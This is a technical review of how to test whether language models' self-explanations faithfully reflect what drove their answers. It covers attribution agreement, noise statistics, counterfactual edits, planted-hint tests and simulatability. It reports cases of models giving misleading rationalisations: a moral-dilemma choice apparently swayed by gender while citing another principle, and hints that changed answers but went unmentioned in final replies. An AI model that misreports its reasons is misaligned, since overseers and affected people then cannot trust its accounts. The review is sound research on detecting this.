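Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Krishna and colleagues found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones, so better software will not remove the disagreement. It advises checking first that both methods explain the same output score for the same units, then comparing how they alter the input. Methods that alter it differently compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect their results to match.

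PSCB passes the first check, but its two methods alter the input differently. Giving both the same padding baseline would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of baseline.

Attribution methods can also agree more on which features matter than on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared Shapley values and LIME on credit-risk models that use tabular data. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but their rankings of those eight had a Kendall's tau of only 0.43, which could easily occur by chance with so few items. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh by Shapley value. If the same holds for text, it is safer to say that a word is among the ten most important than to say it is the most important.

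Admoni and colleagues conclude that each attribution method captures a different notion of importance, partly because training gains measured with one method largely failed to appear with another. Noise could also cause some of this disagreement, because two methods can't agree well if either gives different results from run to run.

### How noise lowers a score

The *reliability* of an attribution is the correlation between two attributions of the same output, each computed with new random samples. If the errors in the answer and explanation attributions are independent, then:

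measured correlation = true correlation × √(answer reliability × explanation reliability)

If the true correlation is 0.4 and both lists have a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. This formula is for Pearson correlation and is only approximate for Spearman.

Noise can also create false differences between models. Suppose two models both have a true correlation of 0.5, but the attributions have a reliability of 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Their measured scores would be 0.40 and 0.20, and the second model would seem much less self-consistent.

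If both attributions use the same set of altered prompts, their errors may not be independent. An unlucky set could distort both lists in the same way and raise the score. Using a different random seed for each attribution avoids this.

Admoni and colleagues report no repeated attributions, so the reliability of PSCB's LIME scores is unknown. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) did repeat its attributions, running 64 alterations of the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" ten times on three older models. The token scores for GPT-3.5 had a standard deviation of only 0.0046 between runs, while those for Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1 varied more. Even with a small standard deviation, the tokens' ranking could change from run to run if their scores were very close together. *Shapley in Context* (2026) instead measures the average difference between an input's rank in a single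 run and its rank after averaging many runs.

The check is still needed when the model is confident in its answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same Shapley method could give different explanations for a confident prediction, and that some disagreement remained with improved estimation.

Small changes to the model can also change which tokens appear important. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of a language model by adding slight random noise to its weights, then ranked the tokens of test sentences by attention. The average Spearman correlation between variants was 0.637. For 88% of neighboring token pairs, the order flipped more than 10% of the time. Neighboring words often carry the same signal, as in "very good", so a small change can shift importance from one to the other. Adding up attributions within phrases before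 comparing the lists should reduce this problem.

Repeating an attribution reveals only random error. Layer integrated gradients has no random sampling, so it should give practically the same list every time, even if that list is wrong. LIME has both random and systematic error. The systematic error arises because LIME estimates each word's importance from prompts with words removed, and taking more samples would not fix those prompts. *LIME-LLM* (2026) fills the gaps with fluent text instead, and it consistently outperformed ordinary LIME on text classifiers over 30 random seeds.

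### What chance alone produces

If two rankings of *m* tokens are unrelated, their Spearman correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of:

1 / √(*m* − 1)

For 26 tokens, the standard deviation is 1 / √25 = 0.2. About one in three unrelated pairs would score above 0.2 or below −0.2, so a score of 0.3 on a single short question is weak evidence of agreement. For 80 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.11.

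Averages over many questions are much more dependable than the score for a single question. Over 100 questions of 26 tokens each, the standard deviation of the average is 0.2 / √100 = 0.02, so an average of 0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance. PSCB's averages come from thousands of questions and are clearly above zero. But an average above zero only shows that the two lists have something in common, which could be the fixed wording of the prompt.

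The formula also assumes that tokens vary independently. If tokens in the same word or phrase tend to have similar contributions, a 26-token question has fewer than 26 independent items, and chance scores spread more widely. A researcher can allow for this by repeatedly shuffling whole phrases in the explanation's list and recording the score each time. The same procedure works for cosine similarity, whose chance level is above zero when most contributions are positive.

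### Picking the best and worst of five

PSCB reports the lowest and highest scores among five explanations, which makes explanations look more different than they typically are. In five random draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average 1.16 standard deviations from the mean. On ECQA, with LIME and the larger Llama model, the averages were 0.051 for the lowest and 0.318 for the highest. The standard deviation between explanations of the same answer is therefore about:

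(0.318 − 0.051) / (2 × 1.16) = 0.115

This is close to the 0.11 that unrelated rankings of 80 tokens would produce by chance. In the sails example, the gap between the best and worst explanations is smaller than five random rankings of that length would produce on average.

Some of LIME's standard deviation of 0.115 would appear even if LIME ran five times on a single explanation. PSCB doesn't include such reruns, but layer integrated gradients offers a rough comparison because it has no sampling error. Its lowest and highest averages on ECQA were 0.34 and 0.49, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.066. If true scores varied by the same amount under LIME, that variation would account for about a third of LIME's variance (0.066² / 0.115² ≈ 0.33), and sampling error would account for the rest. This is a guess, because the true differences between explanations could be larger under one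 method than the other.

If the guess is right, rerunning LIME would lower the average score of the "best" explanations from 0.32 to about 0.23 and raise that of the "worst" from 0.05 to about 0.14. One solution, which PSCB did not use, is to select explanations with one run and report their scores from another.

Parcalabescu and Frank found that CC-SHAP varied little between runs, which is compatible with this because they measured the variation of an average over 100 examples. If each example's score varied by 0.115 between runs, the average would vary by only about 0.0115. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that individual scores are stable.

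### Controls

The most useful control is to repeat both attributions with new random seeds on a sample of questions, perhaps 200. This gives the two reliabilities in the formula above, and dividing the measured score by the square root of their product estimates the true score. If either reliability is below about 0.3, the correction is too uncertain to be very useful, and increasing the number of samples would be better.

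The next two controls are proposals, which no published comparison of answer and explanation attributions has used.

One test adapts the unrelated-sentence control for patching. After the question and the answer, the researcher adds a sentence such as "The museum opens at nine on Sundays" and computes how much each question token contributes to that sentence. The unrelated sentence should be about as long as the explanation so that noise affects both similarly. If the contributions for the unrelated sentence score 0.35 when compared with those for the answer, and the contributions for the explanation score 0.42, most of the explanation's score has nothing to do with explaining. This would be a good test of the high Spearman scores from layer integrated gradients.

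The other test is to have the model explain a different answer. The researcher replaces "windy" in the second prompt with another of the options, asks for an explanation, and compares the explanation's attribution with the original attribution for "windy". If this explanation scores as high as the real one, the score reflects the topic of the question rather than the reasons for the answer. The answer options should be left out of this comparison because each explanation will probably copy the option it explains. Some overlap is legitimate, since "sails" could matter for several answers, so the difference between the two scores is meaningful only as an average over many questions.

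When agreement is high, it is also necessary to check that the shared evidence affects the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this by removing internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought, then measuring how far the answer's probability falls. If the probability barely changes, the overlap is weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful. For words, the same check would be to replace those that rank high for both the answer and the explanation.

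### Counterfactual edits and other tests

Another way to check CC-SHAP is to compare it with tests that work differently. Parcalabescu and Frank did this with seven existing tests, including *counterfactual edits*, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. That test inserts a word or phrase into the input and runs the model again. The new explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the insertion. Otherwise, it passes.

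For example, the base version of LLaMA 2 13B first wrongly picked the ocean sentence in the lobster question. When that sentence became "Lobsters in the least live in the ocean", the model switched to the other option and explained that it is absurd to think lobsters live in the mountains. This is a good reason for the new answer, but the explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "in the least".

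The insertion may also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on other words, and an explanation that names those words would still fail. The check for a mention can itself give the wrong result. In another published example, inserting "offensively" changed the answer of Mistral 7B's chat version. Parcalabescu and Frank list the explanation as passing because it mentions the edit, but the printed explanation does not contain the word.

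A model can also pass by ignoring the insertions. GPT-2 passed on 82% to 91% of examples in three of the five tasks. Parcalabescu and Frank say such weak models look consistent because insertions don't change their answers.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a newer version of the test that corrects for this. Like the object-removal test for vision-language models, the newer version measures how strongly an edit's influence correlates with its mention in the explanation across a whole dataset, but it counts an edit as influential only if it changes the answer. Suppose 20 of 100 edits change the answer, and the explanations mention 10 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. The original test passes 90% of the explanations. The correlation is zero, because the explanations mention half of the edits whether or not the edits change the answer.

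Parcalabescu and Frank found that, of the seven tests, CC-SHAP agreed most with counterfactual edits, but even that agreement is very weak. Across their 55 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the CC-SHAP score and the counterfactual test's pass-or-fail verdict averages about 0.07. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.42, but each comes from 100 examples and has a standard error of about 0.1. Of the 55 correlations, 23 are 0.1 or higher, compared with about 9 expected by chance, so the relationship is probably real. It is too weak to predict one test's result on a particular explanation from the other's.

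The other tests gave more mixed results. One of them, Adding Mistakes, puts an error into a chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. It had the second-highest number of positive correlations with CC-SHAP and the highest number of negative ones.

Weak agreement between tests does not show which one is wrong, and tests other than CC-SHAP also disagree with each other. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava looked at chains of thought that failed one test because they left out a hint that had changed the answer. Other tests judged many of these chains faithful, more than half in some models.

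### Models with known reasons

Without a known right answer, comparing tests can't settle which of them works. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a way to score the tests themselves, called *diagnosticity*. Given pairs of explanations in which *u* is known to be more faithful than *v*, it is the probability that a metric ranks them correctly:

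*D* = *P*(metric scores *u* above *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v*)

Random guessing scores 0.5. The original study was about attributions and used random ones as the unfaithful examples, but random text would not make a believable explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava instead changed the facts a model had learned. In one version Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful only to the first version.

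The tests used two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and mostly involved adding the new fact to the prompt. The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen first, then Gemma. Filler Tokens, the best metric overall, replaces the explanation with dots and measures how far the answer's probability falls.

| Metric | Fact checking | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
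| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 | 0.35, 0.90 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 | 0.32, 0.94 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.81 |

Outside the analogy task, CC-SHAP mostly scores close to chance. Zaman and Srivastava consider the analogy results unreliable because attempts to give the model new facts, which moved countries' capitals, often failed. The analogy scores are also too extreme to come from guessing. In this task, one explanation always says that a city is a capital and the other says that it is merely a city in the country. A metric that consistently rated one wording higher would score near 0 or near 1, and CC-SHAP may have done this.

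An earlier version of the paper has further results for Qwen, in which post-hoc CC-SHAP scored not far from chance. It scored 0.54 on fact checking and 0.58 on counting when the researchers changed the model's weights instead of its prompt. With explanations that the model wrote itself, it scored 0.55 and 0.41.

This is a poor result for CC-SHAP as a test of faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't test what CC-SHAP measures. The two explanations about Rihanna cite different facts, neither of which is in the question. The researchers either held the added fact fixed in the prompt and left it out of the comparison, or edited the model's weights, in which case the fact was not in the prompt. Both explanations could therefore depend on "Rihanna" and "singer" to the same degree. The experiment shows that CC-SHAP rarely detects a false reason that rests on the same words as the true one, but not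 whether it detects an explanation that rests on different words.

The success of Filler Tokens also depends on which probability changes it counts. The published version counts only a fall in the answer's probability as evidence of faithfulness, while the earlier version counted rises too. On fact checking, Gemma's score was 0.28 in the earlier version and 0.89 in the published one. This kind of test can't evaluate counterfactual edits, because it scores fixed explanations and changing the input requires a new one.

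### Other attempts at validation

Later studies have validated metrics in other ways. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of which was known to be more faithful because it stated the influences on its answers more often. All of the paper's new metrics found a statistically significant difference between the models, but one gave the less faithful model the higher score. A validation study therefore has to predict which model will score higher, as well as test whether the scores differ.

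*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, 2026) checked metrics that need only a model's outputs against human annotations of its reasoning. When the answer was correct, the metrics separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning with scores of 0.63 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. When the answer was wrong, no metric was detectably better than chance, and most of the unfaithful reasoning was in these cases. Human annotators can't see what caused an answer either, so their labels are an imperfect standard, but the result is a reason to report validation separately for correct and wrong answers.

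Another test gives the model a hidden influence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) adds the model's own earlier answer to the question and tells the model that an expert considers it correct, or incorrect. A good metric should then give the reasoning a lower faithfulness score, because the model can depend on the added text instead. This design would suit CC-SHAP better than edited facts do, because the influence is in the prompt, where CC-SHAP can compute an attribution for it.

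However, prompted behavior may differ from what models do on their own. Angdembay also instructed seven models to answer first and reason afterwards. Detectors built from these examples did not transfer to the reasoning that people had annotated. Detectors built from cases where a hint changed the answer without being mentioned did, though not for every model and data source.

Directly validating attribution agreement would require a model trained to base its answer and its explanation on different input words. For instance, every question could contain a color and an animal, with the color alone determining the answer. One copy of the model would learn explanations that vary with the color, and another would learn explanations that vary with the animal. Before computing attributions, researchers would replace the color and the animal one at a time to confirm that training had worked. CC-SHAP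 should then give the first copy the higher score on nearly every question.

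## What a mismatch shows about post-hoc rationalisation

A low agreement score can look like proof that the model made its explanation up. Admoni and colleagues draw a cautious version of this conclusion. Because the features that drive an answer often differ from those its explanation emphasizes, they say, post-hoc explanations can misrepresent what shaped the output. The full inference has four steps:

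1. The answer attribution and the explanation attribution differ.
2. The answer and the explanation therefore depended on different words.
3. An accurate explanation would have depended on the same words as the answer, so this one is inaccurate.
4. The explanation sounds reasonable but does not reflect what caused the answer, so it is a post-hoc rationalisation.

The attributions for the answer and the explanation may differ only because they are noisy. Even if the attributions were perfect, a mismatch would show post-hoc rationalisation only if an accurate explanation must depend on the same words as the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues, and Parcalabescu and Frank, consider this condition necessary for faithfulness.

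### An accurate explanation that fails the condition

Suppose a model rejects a loan application exactly when the applicant's debts exceed their income, and after every rejection it writes "The debts exceed the income." The explanation is always true, but once "reject" is in the context, the model can write it without using the two figures. Hiding the figures doesn't change the explanation's probability, so their attributions for the explanation are zero, even though they alone determined the answer.

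A post-hoc explanation can therefore be accurate even when parts of the input contribute differently to it than to the answer. If we also counted the input's influence on the explanation through the answer, accurate explanations would meet a requirement of similar contributions, but false ones would meet it almost automatically too. The requirement is more reasonable when an explanation includes details that the answer doesn't reveal. For example, a model can't reliably write "debts of 9,000 exceed an income of 7,000" without using both figures.

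A mismatch can still be evidence that an explanation is inaccurate, but the evidence is weaker if accurate explanations often mismatch too. If 80% of inaccurate explanations and 50% of accurate ones showed a mismatch, finding one would raise the probability of inaccuracy from 50% to only 62%. The real rates could be even closer together. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* found that CC-SHAP did little better than chance on fact checking, though the explanations in that test may not have rested on different words.

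### Other reasons for a low score

Sometimes the model does build its explanation to fit the answer in its context. Suppose it has a habit of choosing option A, and A is "sails". It can then write a fluent sentence about boats that depends on the word "sails" and little else. To check for this, a researcher can shuffle the options and ask again. If the model chooses whatever is now at A and gives an equally fluent reason, the stated reason did not drive the choice. Testing whether the model will defend a different answer placed in the prompt isn't enough, because a model that can argue for any option may still have had a good reason for its own choice.

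*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misleading reason from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve. The stated principle would have kept the car going straight both times, so gender probably affected the choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The researchers ran each version only once per model, so repeated runs would help rule out a random change of answer.

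An explanation that rules out other options can also draw on more of the input than the answer seems to. Suppose a passage says that Ann is abroad, Ben can't drive and Cara has the keys, and the question is who took the car. The model gives Cara a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, then discusses all three people in its explanation. Replacing "abroad" with "at home" makes Ann four times as likely relative to the others, but Cara's probability falls only to 0.95. The log-probability of "Cara" falls by just 0.03, so "abroad" seems irrelevant to the answer. But the gap between Cara's logit and Ann's shrinks by 1.39. Attributing that gap to the input would show that "abroad" matters for choosing Cara over Ann, so it belongs in the explanation.

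A mismatch can also arise because writing a sentence depends on different input words than choosing a letter does. The answer "D" may depend on the option labels and the instruction to reply with a letter, while almost any sentence about sailing depends on the nouns and verbs in the question. Explanations of pictures may have larger image shares than answers for a similar reason. A researcher can test this by having the model restate the question without justifying anything, then comparing the restatement's attribution with the answer's. If the restatement matches the answer as poorly as the explanation does, the mismatch may come from writing sentences in general. In that case, asking for the answer as a full sentence should bring its attribution closer to the explanation's.

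Repeating the attributions with new random seeds or a second method will usually reveal a faulty measurement. Asking for both an answer and an explanation in a single prompt can also cause a problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on model-written explanations, warns that the request to explain may influence the model's answer. The researcher should therefore attribute the answer given to that same prompt, not one from a separate run without the request.

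### The same words behind a false explanation

High agreement can be misleading too. Suppose a model rejects an applicant who owes 3,000 because it treats small debts as a sign of too little borrowing history. It then explains that the debts are too high. The contributions of debts, income and postcode are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for the answer, and 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 for the explanation. The cosine similarity is:

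(0.70 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.10) / (√0.54 × √0.495) = 0.515 / 0.517 = 0.996

The agreement is almost perfect, but the explanation gets the effect of the debts backwards. An applicant who believed the explanation might pay off the debts and become even less likely to get a loan. A researcher could find the error by raising the debts and asking again, because the model would become more likely to approve the loan.

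An explanation can also leave out a cue that influenced both outputs. Suppose the application includes a note that the branch manager expects a rejection. If the note makes the model more likely both to reject the applicant and to write critically about the debts, it will rank high in both attributions. The agreement score will be high even if the explanation mentions only the debts.

### Testing the text of an explanation

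In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) test whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. In their ICML 2026 slides, they object that attribution tests, such as Parcalabescu and Frank's method, "do not assess the text in the explanation directly".

This objection is largely right. The attribution does depend on the text, because it measures how each input affects that text's probability. But changing "too high" to "too low" would reverse an explanation's meaning and could leave its attribution almost the same.

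Their own measure, *self-consistent sufficiency* (SCSuff), uses the text in four steps:

1. Record the model's output and its explanation.
2. Have the same model write other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. Run the model on each of these inputs.
4. Compare the new outputs with the original output.

If the explanation is sufficient, the outputs should be similar. Given the explanation that debts are too high, the model would probably write applications with large debts. It would then approve many of them, because it actually penalizes small debts. These approvals would reveal an error that was not apparent from the cosine of 0.996.

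Nguyen and colleagues also prove that sufficiency depends on which inputs the test includes. If inputs that fit an explanation can still produce different outputs, the explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "the debts exceed the income" may be sufficient if the model rejects every such applicant in the collection, but it is insufficient if the collection also includes some with wealthy guarantors, whom the model approves. If the model writes the test inputs itself, the result depends on which inputs it generates.

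Even in this favorable setting, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to model size, accuracy, or how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible outputs. SCSuff agreed with tests that alter specific features where those tests could be applied. The highest and lowest scores could also be predicted from the model's hidden states.

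The result suggests that explanations leave out much of what determines an output, but it doesn't show how often models make up their reasons. An insufficient explanation can still be true. For example, "The patient has chest pain" may be a true reason for a diagnosis even though the model would diagnose many other patients with chest pain differently.

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, use another text-based measure, which estimates how strongly an explanation supports the model's prediction. They report that more than 62% of model-written explanations lack this support. A high score wouldn't establish that an explanation is true either, since "the debts are too high" strongly supports a rejection even if something else caused it.

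### Whether explanations help predict a model

The positive evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at ICML 2026. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions from seven datasets, covering topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Developers have since updated these model families.

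For each question, they found a similar one in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Another model then predicted how the tested model would answer the similar question. It always saw the original question and answer, and made one prediction with the explanation and one without it. Five models served as predictors, and the study covered 7,000 pairs of questions. The score, *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

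NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%. The actual scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, with accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Every model's explanations helped on average, but NSG varied by topic, averaging 42.8% on diabetes questions and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

Much of the remaining error was probably avoidable. For Qwen3 32B, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. The difference between 77.8% and 100% comes from the model's inconsistency, which no explanation could remove.

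Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, though some of the predictions would have been wrong without the explanation too. On income questions, these errors were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. This suggests that the errors came more from models' difficulty describing how they used the most relevant facts than from models hiding a social bias.

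To test whether explanations help simply by adding sensible reasoning about the question, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The tested model's own explanations scored higher on NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, average NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models.

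This is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. However, the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it did not require that information. A model could write a useful explanation largely by working out what would justify the answer, as another model would.

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers without identifying what actually caused them. If a model uses a person's occupation but its explanation mentions income, the reader's predictions may still be right whenever occupation and income change together.

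### The argument that every test measures self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that every current test, including their own, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. One reason is that a network can produce consistent outputs through separate routes and contradictory answers using the same parts.

They add that a model can only pass a test provisionally, because a different edit might still reveal an inconsistency. They compare such tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours. A test of the model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector, which uses signals a suspect can't easily suppress. Even with access to those workings, researchers would have to decide how much the processes behind the answer and the explanation could differ before the explanation counted as unfaithful.

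One reply to this argument is to examine the model's internal state, as Yeo and colleagues do with activation patching. This addresses part of the argument, but patching doesn't test whether the explanation describes the process correctly.

Parcalabescu and Frank also stress that there is no ground truth, since people don't know what caused a model's answer. The edited facts in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* provide a ground truth, but only for artificial cases and only when the model adopts the new fact. For fact checking, models almost always assigned a higher probability to the accurate explanation than to the inaccurate one, which suggests that the edits had worked.

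Mayne and colleagues instead define a faithful explanation as one that lets an observer predict the model's later answers. Testing for this still measures self-consistency by Parcalabescu and Frank's standard, because it compares the model's explanation with those answers. That may be enough for a bank that wants to know how a model will treat applicants with larger debts, but developers who want to know whether a model is concealing a goal would also need evidence about its internal process.

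Some researchers are more pessimistic. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. It also notes that a model can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a comma can change an answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that explanations are "outputs like any other" and have no special authority about the answers they accompany. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view but is consistent with the advice not to take explanations on trust.

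*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models on two tasks, recommending advisors and monitoring prompts. The researchers measured whether changing the three features a model cited as most important altered its output, and whether keeping them preserved it. They say that these behavioral scores show dependence under those particular changes and do not reveal the model's internal computations.

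Parcalabescu and Frank's argument is persuasive about tests that an explanation passes. But a failed test can show that an explanation is false if the explanation clearly implies a prediction and that prediction is reliably wrong. A low CC-SHAP score is weaker evidence that an explanation is false, because an accurate explanation can also score low.

### Planting a hint

Another kind of test adds a known influence and checks whether the model's explanation includes it, as Eftekharizadeh did with an expert's opinion. If a model switches to B when "a professor thinks the answer is B" is added to the prompt, the hint almost certainly affected the answer, and the explanation passes if it includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

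*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer, information in the question's metadata, and a supposed leak from the grading system. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint.

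In those cases, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates are higher than the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 that researchers reported in 2025, so low rates are not universal. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also depends partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three methods of deciding this gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

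A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final replies. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress that acknowledgment in the reply. Length could also explain part of the gap, since a longer text is more likely to contain a keyword. A model can also mention a hint without relying on it. Whatever explains the gap, someone who reads only the final reply will usually not learn about the hint.

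Attribution agreement can't detect this omission, because the hint's words can rank high in both attributions whether or not the explanation mentions them. Planted hints can reveal only the influences that researchers thought to test. Mayne and colleagues also warn that the hint test becomes less informative as models improve, because better models are less likely to follow a misleading hint.

The reasons in an explanation can still be true when it omits a hint. Suppose a professor's hint makes a model reconsider option B, and the model then chooses B "because copper conducts electricity". The fact about copper may have contributed to the choice even though the explanation doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava call this incompleteness and argue that hint tests wrongly count it as unfaithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank make the related point that a model can't be expected to report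 an influence it doesn't recognize.

To look for incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for each question. They kept the *n* samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer, counted the *c* that mentioned the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention it:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With a professor's hint, the small model Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. The models rarely mentioned hints in metadata or visual marks, however many samples the researchers drew. They conclude that many omissions of the professor's hint reflect incomplete explanations, since a model that never reported the hint would not improve with more samples.

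Faithful@k rises with k even when the model rarely acknowledges the hint. If 2 of 20 samples mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@10 is 0.76. A user normally sees one explanation, so faithful@1 is the better guide to what that user will learn. Faithful@10 shows only that the model can sometimes report the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model's reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect to the answer without mentioning the hint. The hint changes what the model writes, and the model then uses that text to choose. The reasoning therefore helps determine the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made, but it can still omit why the model reasoned in that direction.

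### How to read the combinations

The agreement score doesn't measure whether the explanation is true, so that needs a separate test. Researchers can change the inputs the explanation names and other likely influences, including any hints, and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. In the table, "true" means the explanation has passed these tests, and "false" means it misstates an influence or leaves out one important enough to mislead the reader.

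| Agreement | Text | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|
| High | True | The explanation describes a real influence, and both outputs depend on similar words. The model may still have used an untested influence or a different process. |
| High | False | The explanation is a rationalisation despite the match. It may get an effect backwards or omit a cue that shaped both outputs. |
| Low | True | The mismatch is not evidence of rationalisation. The answer may have made the reason predictable, the explanation may rule out other options, or the measurement may be poor. |
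| Low | False | The explanation is a rationalisation, and it may rest on different evidence from the answer. Repeated attributions can check the mismatch. Concluding that the model built the explanation from its answer requires showing that the reasons change with the answer in the prompt and depend little on the question. |

If nobody has tested the explanation, a low score is a reason to test it before relying on it. It still needs testing if the score is high, especially when a false explanation could affect someone's loan or medical treatment.

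## Training a model so that the two agree

Researchers can score explanations by attribution agreement, then train a model to write explanations that score higher. Wu and Mooney did this for image regions in 2018, and Admoni and colleagues did it for text with PSCB. Higher scores are valuable if they mean that the explanations now draw on the evidence behind the answers, but scores can rise for other reasons.

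### Preference training on attribution agreement

Admoni and colleagues trained their two small Llama models separately on ECQA and ARC-Easy, as follows:

1. Ask the model a question, record its answer and compute the answer attribution.
2. Sample five explanations of that answer and compute an attribution for each.
3. Rank the five by the Spearman correlation between their attributions and the answer's.
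4. Label the highest-ranked explanation as preferred and the lowest-ranked as rejected.
5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) changes a model's weights so that preferred texts become more probable relative to rejected ones than they were in the original model. A setting controls how far the tuned model may move from the original.

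The tuned model can explain either the original model's answers or its own. The table gives the average Spearman correlation for each case. Each row uses one attribution method for both the training pairs and the scores. LIG is layer integrated gradients.

| Model, dataset and method | Original model does both | Tuned model only explains | Tuned model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECQA, LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
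| Llama 3.1 8B, ECQA, LIG | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy, LIME | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy, LIG | 0.456 | 0.468 | 0.471 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ECQA, LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ECQA, LIG | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy, LIME | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy, LIG | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.462 |

When the tuned model produces both the answer and the explanation, the gains range from about 0.01 to 0.05. In the first row, training lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.3% to 69.7%. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations for plausibility, and the average rating also fell only slightly, from 2.92 out of 3 before training to 2.88 after.

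Sampling error in LIME may have limited the gains by making many of the "preferred" explanations no better than the rejected ones.

Admoni and colleagues report gains as percentages of scores that are often close to zero, which makes the gains look larger than they are. On ARC-Easy, with LIME and the 8B model, the average score of the worst explanation rose from −0.019 to 0.018. They list this as a gain of 92.6% and write that training nearly doubled the score, but a percentage means little when a score crosses zero. The 92.6% is the new score divided by the absolute value of the old one (0.0176 / 0.0190). The score rose by 0.037, less than the 3B model's rise of 0.052 on ECQA with layer integrated gradients, which they list as 14.1%.

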